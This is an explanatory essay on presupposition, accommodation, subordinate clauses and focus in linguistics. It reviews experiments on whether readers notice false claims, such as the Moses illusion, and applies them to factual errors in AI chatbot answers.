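# Presupposed and asserted falsehoods: what readers fail to check, and how often AI answers contain it

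## Presupposition, assertion and focus

Presupposition is the part of a message that the speaker treats as settled. Someone who says "Sam quit smoking" asserts that Sam does not smoke now and presupposes that Sam used to. Philosophers have argued about how this works since Gottlob Frege raised the matter in 1892, and linguists have written about it extensively. In the 1970s psychologists began to ask whether people miss a false claim more often when a speaker presupposes it than when the speaker states it outright. The same question now applies to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because people read a great many of their answers and some are wrong.

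Take one error and keep it fixed. Venus has no moon. Suppose a user asks an AI model for a fact about Venus, and the model has this wrong. The false claim could turn up in the answer in at least five forms:

- as a main clause: "Venus has a moon."
- as a non-restrictive clause: "Venus, which has a moon, is the hottest planet."
- as a definite description: "The moon of Venus is too faint to see without a telescope."
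- as the complement of a factive verb: "Galileo realised that Venus has a moon."
- as the unfocused half of a cleft: "It was a collision that gave Venus a moon."

Only the sentence with the error in its main clause asserts it. An assertion is the point a sentence puts forward for the reader to accept or reject, so a reader who answers "no, it doesn't" rejects the error itself. The other four sentences make a point about the heat of Venus, the faintness of some object, what Galileo knew, or what caused an event. A reader can dispute any of these points without questioning whether the moon exists. In all four sentences, the moon's existence is a "background claim", a general term for any claim that a writer presupposes, puts in a subordinate clause or leaves out of focus.

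The telescope, Galileo and collision sentences each contain a presupposition trigger, a word or construction that brings a presupposition with it. "The moon of Venus" is a definite description, a phrase that refers to something as the one thing that fits it, so a writer who uses it presupposes that Venus has a moon. "Realise" is a factive verb, which means that whoever uses it normally takes the that-clause after it to be true. A cleft uses "It was ... that ..." to split a simple sentence ("A collision gave Venus a moon") in two, and the second half presupposes that something gave Venus a moon. Triggers are common in ordinary prose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many more, including "stop" and "continue", clauses with "before" and "after", proper names, and manner adverbs ("Jamie ducked quickly" presupposes that Jamie ducked), and describes its list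 as a small sample.

### Testing for a presupposition

The standard tests for presupposition are to negate the sentence and to turn it into a question. "Galileo did not realise that Venus has a moon" and "Did Galileo realise that Venus has a moon?" both still convey that Venus has a moon. If the sentence instead asserts that Venus has a moon, negating it removes the error ("Venus does not have a moon"), and turning it into a question leaves the writer uncommitted ("Does Venus have a moon?").

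A presupposition can survive when its sentence is negated. Linguists call this projection, and it distinguishes presuppositions from the ordinary consequences of a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which implies that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal. The negated sentence, "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts", still implies that somebody stole them, but no longer that the knave did something illegal.

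It helps to use more than one test for presupposition. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, which makes this look like a presupposition. But "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't tried it. Projection can also fail when a speaker deliberately blocks it, as in "The moon of Venus isn't faint, because Venus has no moon". Nobody can sensibly say, however, "The moon of Venus is faint, but Venus has no moon". In a plain positive sentence, the writer is as committed to the presupposition as to the assertion. Hints don't carry this commitment. For example, "The knave stole most of the tarts" hints that he left some, but the speaker can add that he in fact stole them all. An error in a definite description is therefore as much an error as the same error in a main clause.

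Replies in conversation give another test for telling presuppositions from assertions. Potts points out in a Stanford linguistics handout that answering "Sam quit smoking" with "No", "Wrong" or "I doubt it" leaves Sam's past smoking unchallenged. To object to that part, a listener has to interrupt with "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that Sam smoked!" The test is imperfect because people can use the same interruption against things that nobody would call presuppositions. It does show that a presupposition is more awkward to reject than an assertion, but not whether people notice presupposed errors less often.

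A non-restrictive clause, usually set off by commas, adds detail without identifying what the sentence is about. "Which has a moon" passes both standard tests, since "Venus, which has a moon, is not the hottest planet" still conveys that Venus has a moon, and so does the corresponding question. The clause is therefore background, but it is not a presupposition in the usual sense, because writers typically use such clauses to tell readers something new, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The difference is noticeable when "Venus has a moon" comes first. "Venus has a moon. The moon of Venus is too faint to see without a telescope" reads smoothly. "Venus has a moon. Venus, which has a moon, is the hottest planet" reads like an editing mistake, because the clause presents as new what the reader has just learned.

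A non-restrictive clause can also be true or false independently of the sentence around it. Kissine and Pantazi (2021), in *Pragmatic Accommodation*, imagine a speaker who confuses Rousseau with Russell and says that Rousseau, who is a French philosopher, is the co-author of the *Principia Mathematica*. The main claim is false, but that doesn't affect the added clause. In the Venus sentence, the clause is false, but removing it leaves a true statement about the hottest planet. "The moon of Venus is too faint to see" can't be repaired this way, because without the moon the sentence has nothing to describe.

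Factive verbs are a less settled case than the tests make them look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an American general who said in 2008, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", and who plainly wasn't taking it for granted that he was. Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, argue that factive verbs, and verbs of change such as "stop", have no presupposition built into their meaning, and that the verbs' meanings and pragmatic principles together predict the projection. The dispute matters little for the Galileo sentence, because on either account its reader comes away believing that there is a moon.

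### Accommodation, and why accepting is not believing

People freely use presuppositions to tell listeners things they have never heard, which is odd if presuppositions are things already settled. Kissine and Pantazi give the example of a colleague who arrives late and explains that her car wouldn't start. Nobody in the room knew she had a car, but they don't stop her to ask about it. They accommodate the presupposition, that is, they accept it, at least for the conversation, so that the sentence makes sense.

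The philosopher Lewis (1979) named this process in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* and gave a rule for it. If someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, other things being equal and "within certain limits". Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules and does not change the count to four. In conversation, the score tends to adjust so that the move becomes legal.

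Lewis held that listeners accommodate a presupposition provided nobody objects, but he said little about the limits of accommodation. One limit is plausibility. If a colleague says she is late because her camel wouldn't wake up, listeners will question whether she has a camel. Other limits depend on the trigger. "Tonight John is having dinner in New York, too" sounds wrong at the start of a conversation, even though everyone knows that many people dine in New York every night, because "too" requires a particular other diner who has already been mentioned.

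A listener can come to share information merely because a speaker acted as though it were shared. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, explains this with an example. Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob has never heard of a sister. Both assume that competent speakers say "my sister" only when they expect the sister's existence to be shared information by the time the listener weighs up what they have said. So once Alice has spoken, both can see that she expects this. Bob also assumes that Alice knows whether she has a sister, so he believes that she has one. The information is now shared, as Alice expected, without either of them having to pretend anything.

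Bob's inference depends on his assumption that Alice knows what she is talking about, which is safe when the subject is her own family. A reader who infers from "the moon of Venus" in an AI answer that Venus has a moon has to assume that the chatbot's astronomy is correct, and the inference is only as reliable as that assumption.

Bob can accept what Alice presupposes without believing it. Stalnaker defines the common ground of a conversation as what everyone in it accepts for the purposes of the conversation, believes that everyone accepts, believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts, and so on. To accept a claim is to treat it as true for some reason. The simplest reason is believing it, but people also accept claims for the sake of argument or to keep matters simple. Suppose Alice says at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the man's cocktail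 glass holds Perrier. If the drink is irrelevant, Bob probably won't correct her, and the claim that the man is drinking a martini becomes part of the common ground even though Bob doesn't believe it.

A reader who doesn't object to "the moon of Venus" may, like Bob, know that Venus has no moon but care only about telescopes. Or the reader may have missed the error, or believed it. The reader is silent in all three cases, which makes it hard to measure what people notice.

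Critics complained early on that accommodation makes the theory untestable, because if a missing presupposition appears whenever someone needs it, no observation could show that sentences ever required one. *Principles of Presupposition in Development* (Aravind, Fox and Hackl, 2022) answers this complaint with indirect evidence from adults and young children, though only for "the" and "too". Participants chose which of two listeners a sentence was meant for. When only one listener already knew the presupposed information, both age groups reliably picked that listener. When that listener also knew what the sentence asserted, so that telling him would be pointless, adults switched to the other listener, who would have to accommodate, but children did not reliably do so. This is what one would expect if the requirement is real and accommodation is a further skill that people acquire later.

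Presupposed content can also be the most important part of a sentence. Content is at-issue when it bears on the question under discussion. If a user asks which planet is hottest, the heat of Venus is at-issue and its moon is not. In general, assertions are at-issue and presuppositions are not. But a school's note to parents might begin "We regret that children cannot accompany their parents". The verb "regret" presents the ban as already known, even though the school is sending the note to announce it. Kissine and Pantazi describe such cases as at-issue information that the speaker conveys indirectly, by exploiting how readily people accommodate presuppositions.

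### Topic and focus

Sentences also divide into topic and focus. The topic is what the information in a sentence is about, and the focus is the part that the speaker presents as new or contrasting. Speakers mark focus with stress. In "MARY ate all the biscuits", the focus is Mary and the topic is that somebody ate them. Writers have to rely on word order and on constructions such as the cleft. "It was a collision that gave Venus a moon" puts "a collision" in focus and leaves "gave Venus a moon" out of it.

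The classic demonstration that this matters comes from the philosopher Peter Strawson, who in 1964 compared two sentences about a man who does not exist:

- "The king of France is bald."
- "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France."

Strawson thought we naturally say that the question of truth or falsity doesn't arise for "The king of France is bald", because there is no king of France. But we are inclined to say that a sentence about the king of France visiting an exhibition is just false, even though it contains the same faulty description. He explained that the first sentence is about the king, so without him there is nothing to assess, whereas the second is about the exhibition, and the king is only part of what the speaker says about it. The judgement also shifts with the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who asks for famous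 bald contemporaries and gets the reply "The king of France is bald". The reply sounds plainly false, because the topic is now which famous people are bald.

Philosophers disagree about what the pair shows. Strawson concluded that a definite description outside the topic carries no presupposition. Kai von Fintel argued in 2004 that "the king of France" always presupposes a king, and that only our judgments of truth and falsity vary. If von Fintel is right, an experimenter can move the focus while holding the presupposition constant, whereas on Strawson's view moving the focus onto the description removes the presupposition.

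Phrases that normally carry presuppositions can also be in focus. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025), in *Presupposition*, contrast "The Club's President had dinner with JOHN" with "The Club's PRESIDENT had dinner with John". When JOHN is stressed, the existence of a president stays entirely in the background. When PRESIDENT is stressed, the same information becomes, on one linguist's description, a secondary main point. The false presupposition that Venus has a moon can likewise appear in either position. It is in the topic in "The moon of Venus is too faint to see", and in focus in "The probe photographed the moon of Venus" when that sentence answers a question about what the probe photographed.

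Clefts make the effects of presupposition and focus hard to separate. The second half of "It was a collision that gave Venus a moon" is out of focus and, on the usual view, presupposed. Giunta and colleagues report that some linguists reject the usual view and regard the cleft purely as a device for marking topic and focus. These linguists argue that "It is Mary that travelled to Paris" is appropriate only if the listeners are thinking at that moment about somebody's having travelled there, whereas they can take Mary's existence for granted without thinking about it. A reader might overlook an error in the second half of a cleft because it was presupposed or because it was out of focus, and we cannot tell which from the cleft alone.

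Researchers have taken three positions on why readers miss falsehoods. Some hold that presupposing or subordinating a claim lowers the scrutiny it gets by relaxing epistemic vigilance, psychologists' term for the checks people apply to what others tell them before believing it. Others hold that whether readers notice a falsehood depends on which part of the sentence is in focus. This view draws on semantic illusions, in which people who know the right word still fail to notice a wrong one close to it in meaning. A third group holds that presupposing a falsehood does not by itself mislead.

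## The view that readers examine presupposed and subordinate claims less

On this view, a writer who mentions "the moon of Venus" signals that the moon's existence is settled, and a reader who accepts this will check only what the sentence asserts, if anything, such as how faint the moon is. Hutchinson suggested in 1971 that listeners may examine presupposed information less critically than a sentence's focal information, and may therefore be more inclined to believe it. Lombardi Vallauri (2021), in *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*, offers a theory of why people would check presupposed information less. By then, psychologists had been testing for decades whether they do.

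### Why a presupposition might escape checking

Krebs and Dawkins argued in 1984 that animals signal partly to manipulate one another, so evolution should also have given them some "sales-resistance", or resistance to manipulation. Lombardi Vallauri applies this argument to people. On this view, we become more critical when we notice that somebody is trying to change our beliefs, and an assertion makes the attempt obvious because it presents a speaker who wants us to accept a claim. A picture does not make the attempt obvious. For example, an advertiser can show a good-looking family eating cornflakes in an elegant house, and viewers may come to associate the cereal with that kind of life. Stating that people who eat the cereal become good-looking and rich would convince hardly anyone. Lombardi Vallauri argues that when advertisers have to use words, implicit forms such as presupposition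 are the closest they can get to a picture.

The theory also depends on who seems to be the source of a claim. Someone who asserts a claim takes responsibility for introducing it. When a speaker presupposes it instead, listeners feel that it comes at least partly from their own knowledge. People are more willing to trust conclusions they think they reached themselves, a tendency that Lombardi Vallauri calls the egocentric bias. This weakens what Dan Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance, so listeners are less likely to check the claim.

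Listeners work this way because speech arrives quickly, and anyone who stops to examine one phrase misses the next. They therefore settle for a rough understanding of some parts of what they hear, and presuppositions help them choose which parts. Lombardi Vallauri imagines a speaker who wants to say that, shortly before the speaker's birth, the listener's mother drove the speaker's mother to a film festival in Berlin. Without presuppositions, the speaker would have to begin with "I exist", "You have a mother" and "There are cities", and then announce that one of the cities is called Berlin. Because the speaker can presuppose all this, the listener only has to recognise Berlin. Speakers can also presuppose minor information that is new to the listener. A woman who asks a friend to ring *Vanity Fair* and cancel her subscription doesn't need to announce first that she has one.

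Presupposition causes problems when the presupposed claim is both new and doubtful, because listeners still examine it only lightly. A Citroën advertisement read, "Don't watch the world with someone else's eyes. Open yours." This presupposes that the readers' eyes are closed. Lombardi Vallauri thinks readers would have found the claim false and insulting if Citroën had asserted it. Readers have more time than listeners, but on this account they still apply habits that the brain developed for speech.

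Lombardi Vallauri writes mostly about propaganda and advertising, but in the theory, readers respond to the form of the sentence. If the theory is right, they examine an honest mistake in a definite description as little as they would examine a lie.

Persuaders seem to believe that doubtful claims are more persuasive when left implicit. Lombardi Vallauri and Masia analysed about a million characters, divided equally among eight kinds of text. Implicit constructions carrying doubtful claims took up 21% of the political speeches and 0.08% of the university lessons. These figures include hints and vague expressions as well as presuppositions, and they depend on the analysts' view of which claims were doubtful. They also show only what politicians do, and politicians could be wrong about what persuades people.

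Measurements of mental effort give the theory mixed support. Irwin and colleagues found in 1982 that people process a noun faster after "the" than after "a", which fits the idea that presupposed material gets lighter treatment. But Lombardi Vallauri acknowledges that recent recordings of brain activity show more processing effort for presuppositions and topics than for assertions and focused material. Lombardi Vallauri answers that accommodating an unfamiliar presupposition takes effort, which leaves less for judging whether it is true. That may be right, but if light and heavy processing can both lead to poor checking, measuring effort can't show how well readers checked. To find that out, experimenters have to plant errors and count how many of them readers catch.

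### Errors that conflict with a picture

Hornby (1974), in *Surface structure and presupposition*, planted errors in descriptions of pictures. Participants heard a sentence, saw a picture for a fraction of a second, and decided whether the sentence described it correctly. Some sentences were clefts, such as "It is the girl that is riding the bicycle", which presupposes that somebody is riding the bicycle and puts the girl in focus. A picture of a boy on a bicycle contradicts the focus, and a picture of a girl on a scooter contradicts the presupposition. Others were pseudoclefts, which divide the information the same way but begin with a phrase like "The one who is riding the bicycle".

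Participants made more mistakes when the picture contradicted the presupposition. In a second experiment, Hornby found that marking a presupposition with several grammatical features made it stronger than marking it with one.

Langford and Holmes reported a related result in 1979. Their participants read a sentence such as "It's the cupboard that the woman is pushing", looked at a picture and pressed a button to say whether the sentence matched it. They took longer to respond when the error was in the presupposed part than in the asserted part. Lombardi Vallauri takes this to mean that people form a less clear mental representation of what a speaker presupposes.

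*Evaluating information for truthfulness* (Baker and Wagner, 1987) gives a more modest explanation of Hornby's result. Participants couldn't take in the whole picture in a fraction of a second, so they looked for whatever the sentence had made most important and often missed the scooter. To catch the false presupposition that Venus has a moon, a reader would have to compare it with something they have known for years. Hornby didn't test whether people also fail to make that kind of comparison.

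### Errors that conflict with what readers know

Baker had already shown in 1985 that readers can miss errors of this kind. College students read a passage about how governors win over legislators, in which one sentence began "As governor of Montana, Ronald Reagan", although Reagan had governed California. When Baker asked the students to underline anything hard to understand, 24% noticed the error, compared with 51% when she warned them that some passages would conflict with what they knew. When asked later, most of them knew which state Reagan had governed.

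Baker suspected the phrase's position had helped hide the error. "As governor of Montana" only adds something about Reagan, and the main point of the sentence is that he used to invite legislators to his home. But the students had all read the error in the same place, so there is no way to tell whether they would have noticed it elsewhere.

Baker and Wagner therefore put the same errors in two places. They wrote 60 pairs of simple statements about familiar topics, and asked 28 undergraduates to rate how sure they were that each statement was true or false. One statement in each pair was false because of a single word, as in "Whales are the largest amphibians on earth". Baker and Wagner kept the 36 pairs that the students had judged correctly with the most confidence. They then combined each pair into a sentence with a main clause and a non-restrictive clause, in two versions. One pair, slightly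 shortened here, became:

- The liver, which only humans have, is often damaged by heavy drinking.
- The liver, which is often damaged by heavy drinking, is something only humans have.

Both versions contain the same true claim and the same false one, and differ only in which one the writer subordinates. The choice of non-restrictive clauses came from guides to English composition, which advise writers to put important ideas in main clauses and lesser ones in modifiers, so that the lesser ones don't attract too much attention.

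In the first experiment, 32 undergraduates listened to 64 recorded sentences. Each student heard 18 with a false main clause and 18 with a false subordinate clause, mixed with true sentences and sentences with other structures. They had ten seconds to say "true" or "false" for each one. On average, they correctly said "false" to 16.00 of the 18 with a false main clause (89%) and 14.59 of the 18 with a false subordinate clause (81%). The difference was statistically reliable both across students and across sentences, so a few careless students or a few odd sentences can't explain it.

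The eight-point drop is larger when measured by the errors missed. The students missed 2.00 false facts in main clauses and 3.41 in subordinate clauses, about 70% more. They missed these even though they knew that some sentences were false and their only task was to find them.

The subordinate clause always came in the middle of the sentence and the main clause always finished it, so the students may have partly forgotten the subordinate clause by the time they answered. Baker and Wagner thought this unlikely, because hearing a sentence and answering rarely took more than seven seconds in total. They also asked other people to repeat each sentence word for word, and nobody had difficulty.

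In their second experiment, 63 undergraduates read 20 short paragraphs, averaging about 95 words, at their own pace. They could reread as much as they liked. Their task was to underline anything false and explain what was wrong with it. Fourteen paragraphs contained one of the planted errors. The other six contained either no errors or two, so the students couldn't assume there was exactly one per paragraph.

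For 33 of the students, the sentences had a subordinate clause. The error was in that clause in some sentences, such as "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians, is a kind of picture writing," and in the main clause in others. The other 30 students read compound sentences, which join two claims of equal rank with "and", such as "Hieroglyphics is usually associated with the Russians and is a kind of picture writing." The error came first in some of these sentences and second in others.

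Afterwards the students answered a multiple-choice question about each fact. They gave the answer they believed to be correct and then the answer that had appeared in the paragraph. Baker and Wagner used the first answer to exclude errors that students had missed because they did not know the fact. For example, a student who underlined five of seven errors but knew the truth about only one of the other two scored five out of six. The researchers used the second answer to test whether the student remembered the false claim.

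| Type of sentence | Place of the error | Detection rate | Recognised the false claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a subordinate clause | Subordinate clause, which came first | 69% | 92% |
| With a subordinate clause | Main clause, which came second | 80% | 89% |
| Compound | First half | 78% | 92% |
| Compound | Second half | 79% | 91% |

The early position of the errors doesn't by itself explain why students missed them. Students missed more errors in the first claim of a sentence only when that claim was subordinate, not when it was the first half of a compound sentence. The difference between the two types of sentence was statistically reliable, though not by a wide margin.

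The memory test also rules out the explanation that students skipped the subordinate clauses altogether. They missed 31% of the false claims in these clauses but failed to recognise only 8%, so they must have read many of the claims they didn't question. The test was easy, since the false answer was one of three printed options. Baker and Wagner accept that a test of unaided recall might have revealed differences, but their test only had to show that students had read the words.

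If readers save effort on background claims and use it to check the main point, the students should have caught more errors in main clauses than in compound sentences, where the two claims have equal weight. They caught about the same share in each, 80% in main clauses and 78% to 79% in compound sentences. The students seem to have checked subordinate clauses less without checking main clauses more. The comparison is between two small groups, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

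The sample paragraph that students saw before they began could have exaggerated the effect. Its error was in a main clause at the end of a sentence, which may have taught them where to look. But readers of compound sentences showed no preference for the second half, which suggests that the example didn't simply lead students to focus on the ends of sentences.

Baker and Wagner expected the gap to be wider in ordinary reading, when nobody has told the reader to look for errors. Neither of the 1987 experiments included unwarned readers, so the size of the gap for them is unknown. The expectation is plausible because a warning alone doubled detection of the Montana error, but that result shows only that unwarned readers catch fewer errors overall.

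### Unimportant, or already settled?

Baker and Wagner say that readers check a subordinate clause less because its grammar marks it as unimportant, whereas Lombardi Vallauri says that people check a claim less mainly because the writer treats it as something they already accept. This second explanation doesn't fit non-restrictive clauses well, because they usually tell readers something new. But Lombardi Vallauri also allows that people save effort on new information that is marginal, like the magazine subscription, which is close to Baker and Wagner's view.

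A 1982 study by Baker and Anderson also suggests that importance matters. Readers were more likely to notice a contradiction within a passage when it involved a main idea than when it involved a detail. The importance in that study came from the passage's content, not its grammar.

A result from the same year suggests that people don't always check familiar-looking information less. Glenberg and colleagues gave readers passages in which one sentence contradicted the sentence before it, such as a sentence about the stability of political opinion following one about its fluctuation. Some readers saw the phrase "this stability", which presents the stability as already mentioned, and others saw a version that presented it as new. Readers of the "this stability" version noticed the contradiction more often.

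Baker and Wagner explain the difference by what readers have to compare. When readers see "this", they look back for the earlier mention of stability and find fluctuation instead. "The moon of Venus" also prompts readers to look for something they already know, but if the text hasn't mentioned a moon, nothing in it contradicts the phrase. Readers notice the error only if they compare the phrase with their own knowledge of Venus. Presenting a claim as familiar may therefore help readers catch a writer's inconsistencies and still leave plain factual errors unnoticed.

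### Do readers judge only the main clause?

People who answer "true" to a sentence with a false subordinate clause may have noticed the error but decided that it didn't count because the sentence's main point was correct. According to some theories of meaning, a sentence with a non-restrictive clause makes two separate claims, each with its own truth value, so a reader asked for a single verdict might reasonably judge only the main clause. If the students in Baker and Wagner's first experiment did this, the results would show how people grade sentences but very little about what they notice.

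Syrett and Koev (2014), in *Experimental Evidence for the Truth Conditional Contribution and Shifting Information Status*, tested how people judge sentences with appositives. These include non-restrictive clauses and shorter phrases such as "a lawyer" in "Harry Potter, a lawyer, went to Hogwarts". In one experiment, undergraduates judged sentences true or false and rated their confidence. Most of the falsehoods were glaring. When the main clause was true but an appositive in the middle of the sentence was false, as in "Australia, which is a planet, is in the Southern hemisphere", only 6% of answers were "true". This was close to the 3% for sentences with a false main clause and a true appositive. Participants were very confident, with average ratings of 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5.

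People forced to choose between "true" and "false" could have picked "false" merely because the sentence wasn't quite true. Syrett and Koev therefore gave 25 other undergraduates a five-point scale from "false" to "true", with a middle option for sentences that were neither. The students chose one of the two "false" ratings for 92.5% of the sentences with a false appositive, and the middle option for only 0.5%. The share rated false was almost the same, 93%, for sentences that joined a true and a false claim with "and".

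So when people notice a false subordinate clause, they nearly always judge the whole sentence false. The 6% who answered "true" to the Australia type of sentence include anyone who missed the error, so at most 6% noticed it and still answered "true". In Baker and Wagner's first experiment, students answered "true" to 19% of the sentences with a false subordinate clause, although they were explicitly told to answer "false" if any information in the sentence was false. A few of them may have judged only the main clause, but this is unlikely to explain most of those "true" answers.

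The objection has a little support. When Syrett and Koev made the false clause inflammatory ("Australia, which is part of the Axis of Evil"), the share of "true" answers rose to 16%. They suggest that participants occasionally overlooked such an outrageous clause and judged the rest of the sentence.

Baker and Wagner's underlining task avoids most of this difficulty, because it doesn't ask for a verdict on the sentence. A student who noticed that hieroglyphics had nothing to do with the Russians could underline "Russians", whatever he or she thought of the sentence as a whole. An underline counted even if the student explained the error badly. Students could still have noticed an error and considered it too minor to mark, but they were told to identify the false facts, and marking one took only a stroke of the pen. The 11-point gap in this task is therefore better evidence about noticing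 than the eight-point gap in the first experiment.

The objection applies more strongly to studies that ask for a true-or-false verdict on a presupposition. Syrett and Koev included some sentences with false definite descriptions, such as "The state of Boston hosts a marathon every year". Participants rated 67% of these sentences false, 27% true and 6% neither. They almost always rejected sentences about "the King of New Jersey" or "Barack Obama's husband", but their answers on "the state of Boston" were spread across the whole scale. Somebody can know that Boston is a city and still think the sentence is right about the marathon. But participants gave "false" ratings 90% of the time when a false claim followed the factive verb "regret", so the problem depends on the presupposition trigger.

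This affects how much we can conclude from the picture experiments. Hornby's participants judged whether a sentence described a picture correctly, and some who saw the girl on the scooter may have thought that "It is the girl" was right enough. The slower responses in Langford and Holmes's experiment could come from uncertainty about how to answer as well as difficulty noticing the error. Syrett and Koev didn't test clefts, so we can't tell from their results how often either of these happened.

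The clause's position in the sentence may also matter. In other experiments, Syrett and Koev found that people sometimes treat a non-restrictive clause at the end of a sentence as part of its main point. Participants used a direct "That's not true" to reject such clauses nearly a third of the time, but seldom to reject clauses in the middle. Baker and Wagner put all their subordinate clauses in the middle, so their figures may understate how easily readers catch an error at the end, as in "The probe flew past Venus, which has a moon."

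### Children and adults

If people scrutinize presuppositions less because of how they process speech, children should do so too. In *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development*, Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2026) tested 7-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults. Participants watched short videos and judged whether spoken sentences about the videos were true. Some sentences asserted something false, while others presupposed something false in either their focus or their topic.

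People in all three age groups were more likely to accept false information when the speaker presupposed it. Presuppositions in the topic affected 10-year-olds, and possibly 7-year-olds, more than adults. Lombardi Vallauri co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for the theory, but it extends the evidence beyond the undergraduates who took part in most of the earlier experiments.

The children's results fit the idea that accommodation uses effort people could otherwise spend on checking, since children presumably have less to spare. The fit is weaker because the youngest group did not show the clearest effect. The task also asked for true-or-false verdicts, so a child who said "true" may have noticed the wrong detail but not thought it enough to make the sentence false, as an adult may with the state of Boston.

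The difference between topic and focus in the children's answers raises a problem for the whole view. In every experiment with clefts or subordinate clauses, the false claims that people missed were also outside the focus of the sentence. People could have missed them because they examine out-of-focus claims less, whether or not those claims are presupposed.

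## The view that focus, not presupposition, decides what readers notice

On this view, readers analyse the focused words in detail and check the rest only roughly against what they know, whether or not the writer presupposes it. Someone who reads "It was a collision that gave Venus a moon" thinks about the collision, and the rest seems fine because moons are associated with planets. The same reader could miss the false claim that Venus has a moon in a sentence that plainly asserts it, if some other word is in focus. And if a writer puts "the moon of Venus" in focus, the reader should notice the error, even though the writer still presupposes that the moon exists.

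The idea of a rough match comes from research on semantic illusions. Song and Schwarz think the best-supported explanation of these illusions is that people check a question in two steps. They first compare it loosely with what they know, and they inspect the wording only if something looks wrong. If a wrong word is close enough in meaning to the right one, they don't inspect the wording. On the focus view, the first comparison is stricter for words in focus.

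### The Moses question

In the best-known semantic illusion, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked college students, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most answered "two", although Noah took the animals. Erickson and Mattson had warned them that some questions would contain wrong names. The students read each question aloud before answering, so they couldn't have skipped the name. Afterwards the students had to say who took the animals on the ark, so the researchers could rule out ignorance as the explanation.

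*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) reports an illusion rate of 52% for this experiment, meaning that the students answered about half of the faulty questions as though nothing was wrong. The exact figure means little because there were only four such questions.

The students might have noticed the wrong name and answered anyway because they could tell what the question meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some participants to ignore wrong names and answer the question as intended, and telling others to catch the wrong names. Ignoring the names was faster and more accurate. If people always noticed a wrong name and chose to overlook it, catching it should have been at least as easy. In another of their experiments, where the words appeared one at a time, people who missed a wrong name had still read it more slowly than the other content words, so they hadn't skipped it.

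The wrong word has to be fairly close in meaning to the right one. When van Oostendorp and de Mul varied this closeness in Dutch statements, the illusion rate was 29% for closely related names and 16% for less related ones, according to Büttner. A sentence can also seem right because it fits a familiar situation. Barton and Sanford included a question about where to bury the survivors of a crash in a short questionnaire on social issues. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% of people noticed the problem when the crash involved a plane, compared with 73% to 93% when it involved a bicycle. Most people associate plane crashes with burials, so the question seemed to make sense.

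Erickson and Mattson considered whether focus caused the Moses illusion, because a "how many" question draws attention to the number of animals and away from Moses. They turned their questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark", and asked students to judge them true or false. Students still accepted 27% of the faulty statements, so Erickson and Mattson ruled out focus as the explanation.

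Baker and Wagner objected that statements have a focus too. They cited the linguist Halliday, who argued that people often treat what comes early in a sentence as given and what comes later as new. If that's right, the students may have taken Moses for granted and checked only the number of animals.

Later experiments give this explanation little support. In 1997, van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans put the wrong word near the beginning or near the end of Dutch statements. The illusion rates for closely related words were 25% and 24%. Büttner varied the position of the wrong word in English and German statements and found no reliable effect, although German speakers often use word order to mark focus. Position alone doesn't seem to determine which words readers check.

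But Erickson and Mattson were wrong to dismiss focus. The question form may contribute to the illusion even though the illusion persists in statements. The illusion rate fell when they switched from questions to statements. They also switched from a computer screen to printed booklets, which makes the two rates hard to compare, but when they later used questions in booklets, the rate was 36%, still higher than for statements. Büttner then presented the same facts in both forms and found more illusions with questions.

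Anyone who asks the Moses question presupposes that Moses took animals on the ark, but the matching statement asserts it. Students missed the error in more than a quarter of the statements, so people can also overlook asserted falsehoods.

### Moving the focus

In 1988, Brédart and Modolo moved the focus with clefts, which mark it much more clearly than word order does. They worked in French, with one sentence on each sheet of paper, and asked people to judge whether the sentences were true. In English, their two versions of the Moses sentence would be:

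- It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark.
- It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the ark.

In another study with a knowledge check, Büttner reports an illusion rate of 9% when the wrong name was in focus and 34% when something else was. This 25-point gap is much wider than the eight to eleven points that Baker and Wagner found between main and subordinate clauses, although the tasks and materials differed too much for a close comparison.

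One objection is that readers may have missed errors in some clefts because they were working out the grammar. In most of the clefts with the wrong name in focus, the focused word was the subject of the verb, as in "It was Moses who took ...". In most of the others, the focused words were the object, as in "It was two animals that Moses took ...". People find object clefts harder to understand.

Brédart and Docquier answered this objection in 1989 by keeping the grammar the same and underlining and capitalising either the wrong name or another word. The illusion rate was 14% when they emphasised the wrong name and 32% when they emphasised another word, which is close to the earlier result.

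Capital letters could also make people suspicious, so that they reject more statements, including true ones. Kamas, Reder and Ayers found some evidence for this in 1996. Their participants first studied correct statements, some with the key name in capitals ("NOAH took two animals of each kind on the ark"), and then answered questions. Studying the capitalised name helped them catch wrong names later, but they also objected more often to questions with no error. In another experiment, the capitals were in the question itself and the instructions did not mention them. Participants responded correctly to 66% of the faulty questions when the wrong name was in capitals and 53% when it wasn't. This time they got better at telling faulty questions from sound ones, though they also became more willing to object.

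Part of the focus effect is probably suspicion of the focused word. The same may be true of clefts, since "It was Moses who ..." gives someone who is looking for errors a reason to suspect "Moses". The rest of the effect appears to be a real improvement in noticing errors.

### Changing a word the second time

Researchers have also used text-change experiments, which don't require false statements, to measure how closely people attend to focused words. People read or hear a short passage twice, sometimes with one word changed the second time, and say whether anything changed. They should notice a change more easily if they analysed the original word carefully.

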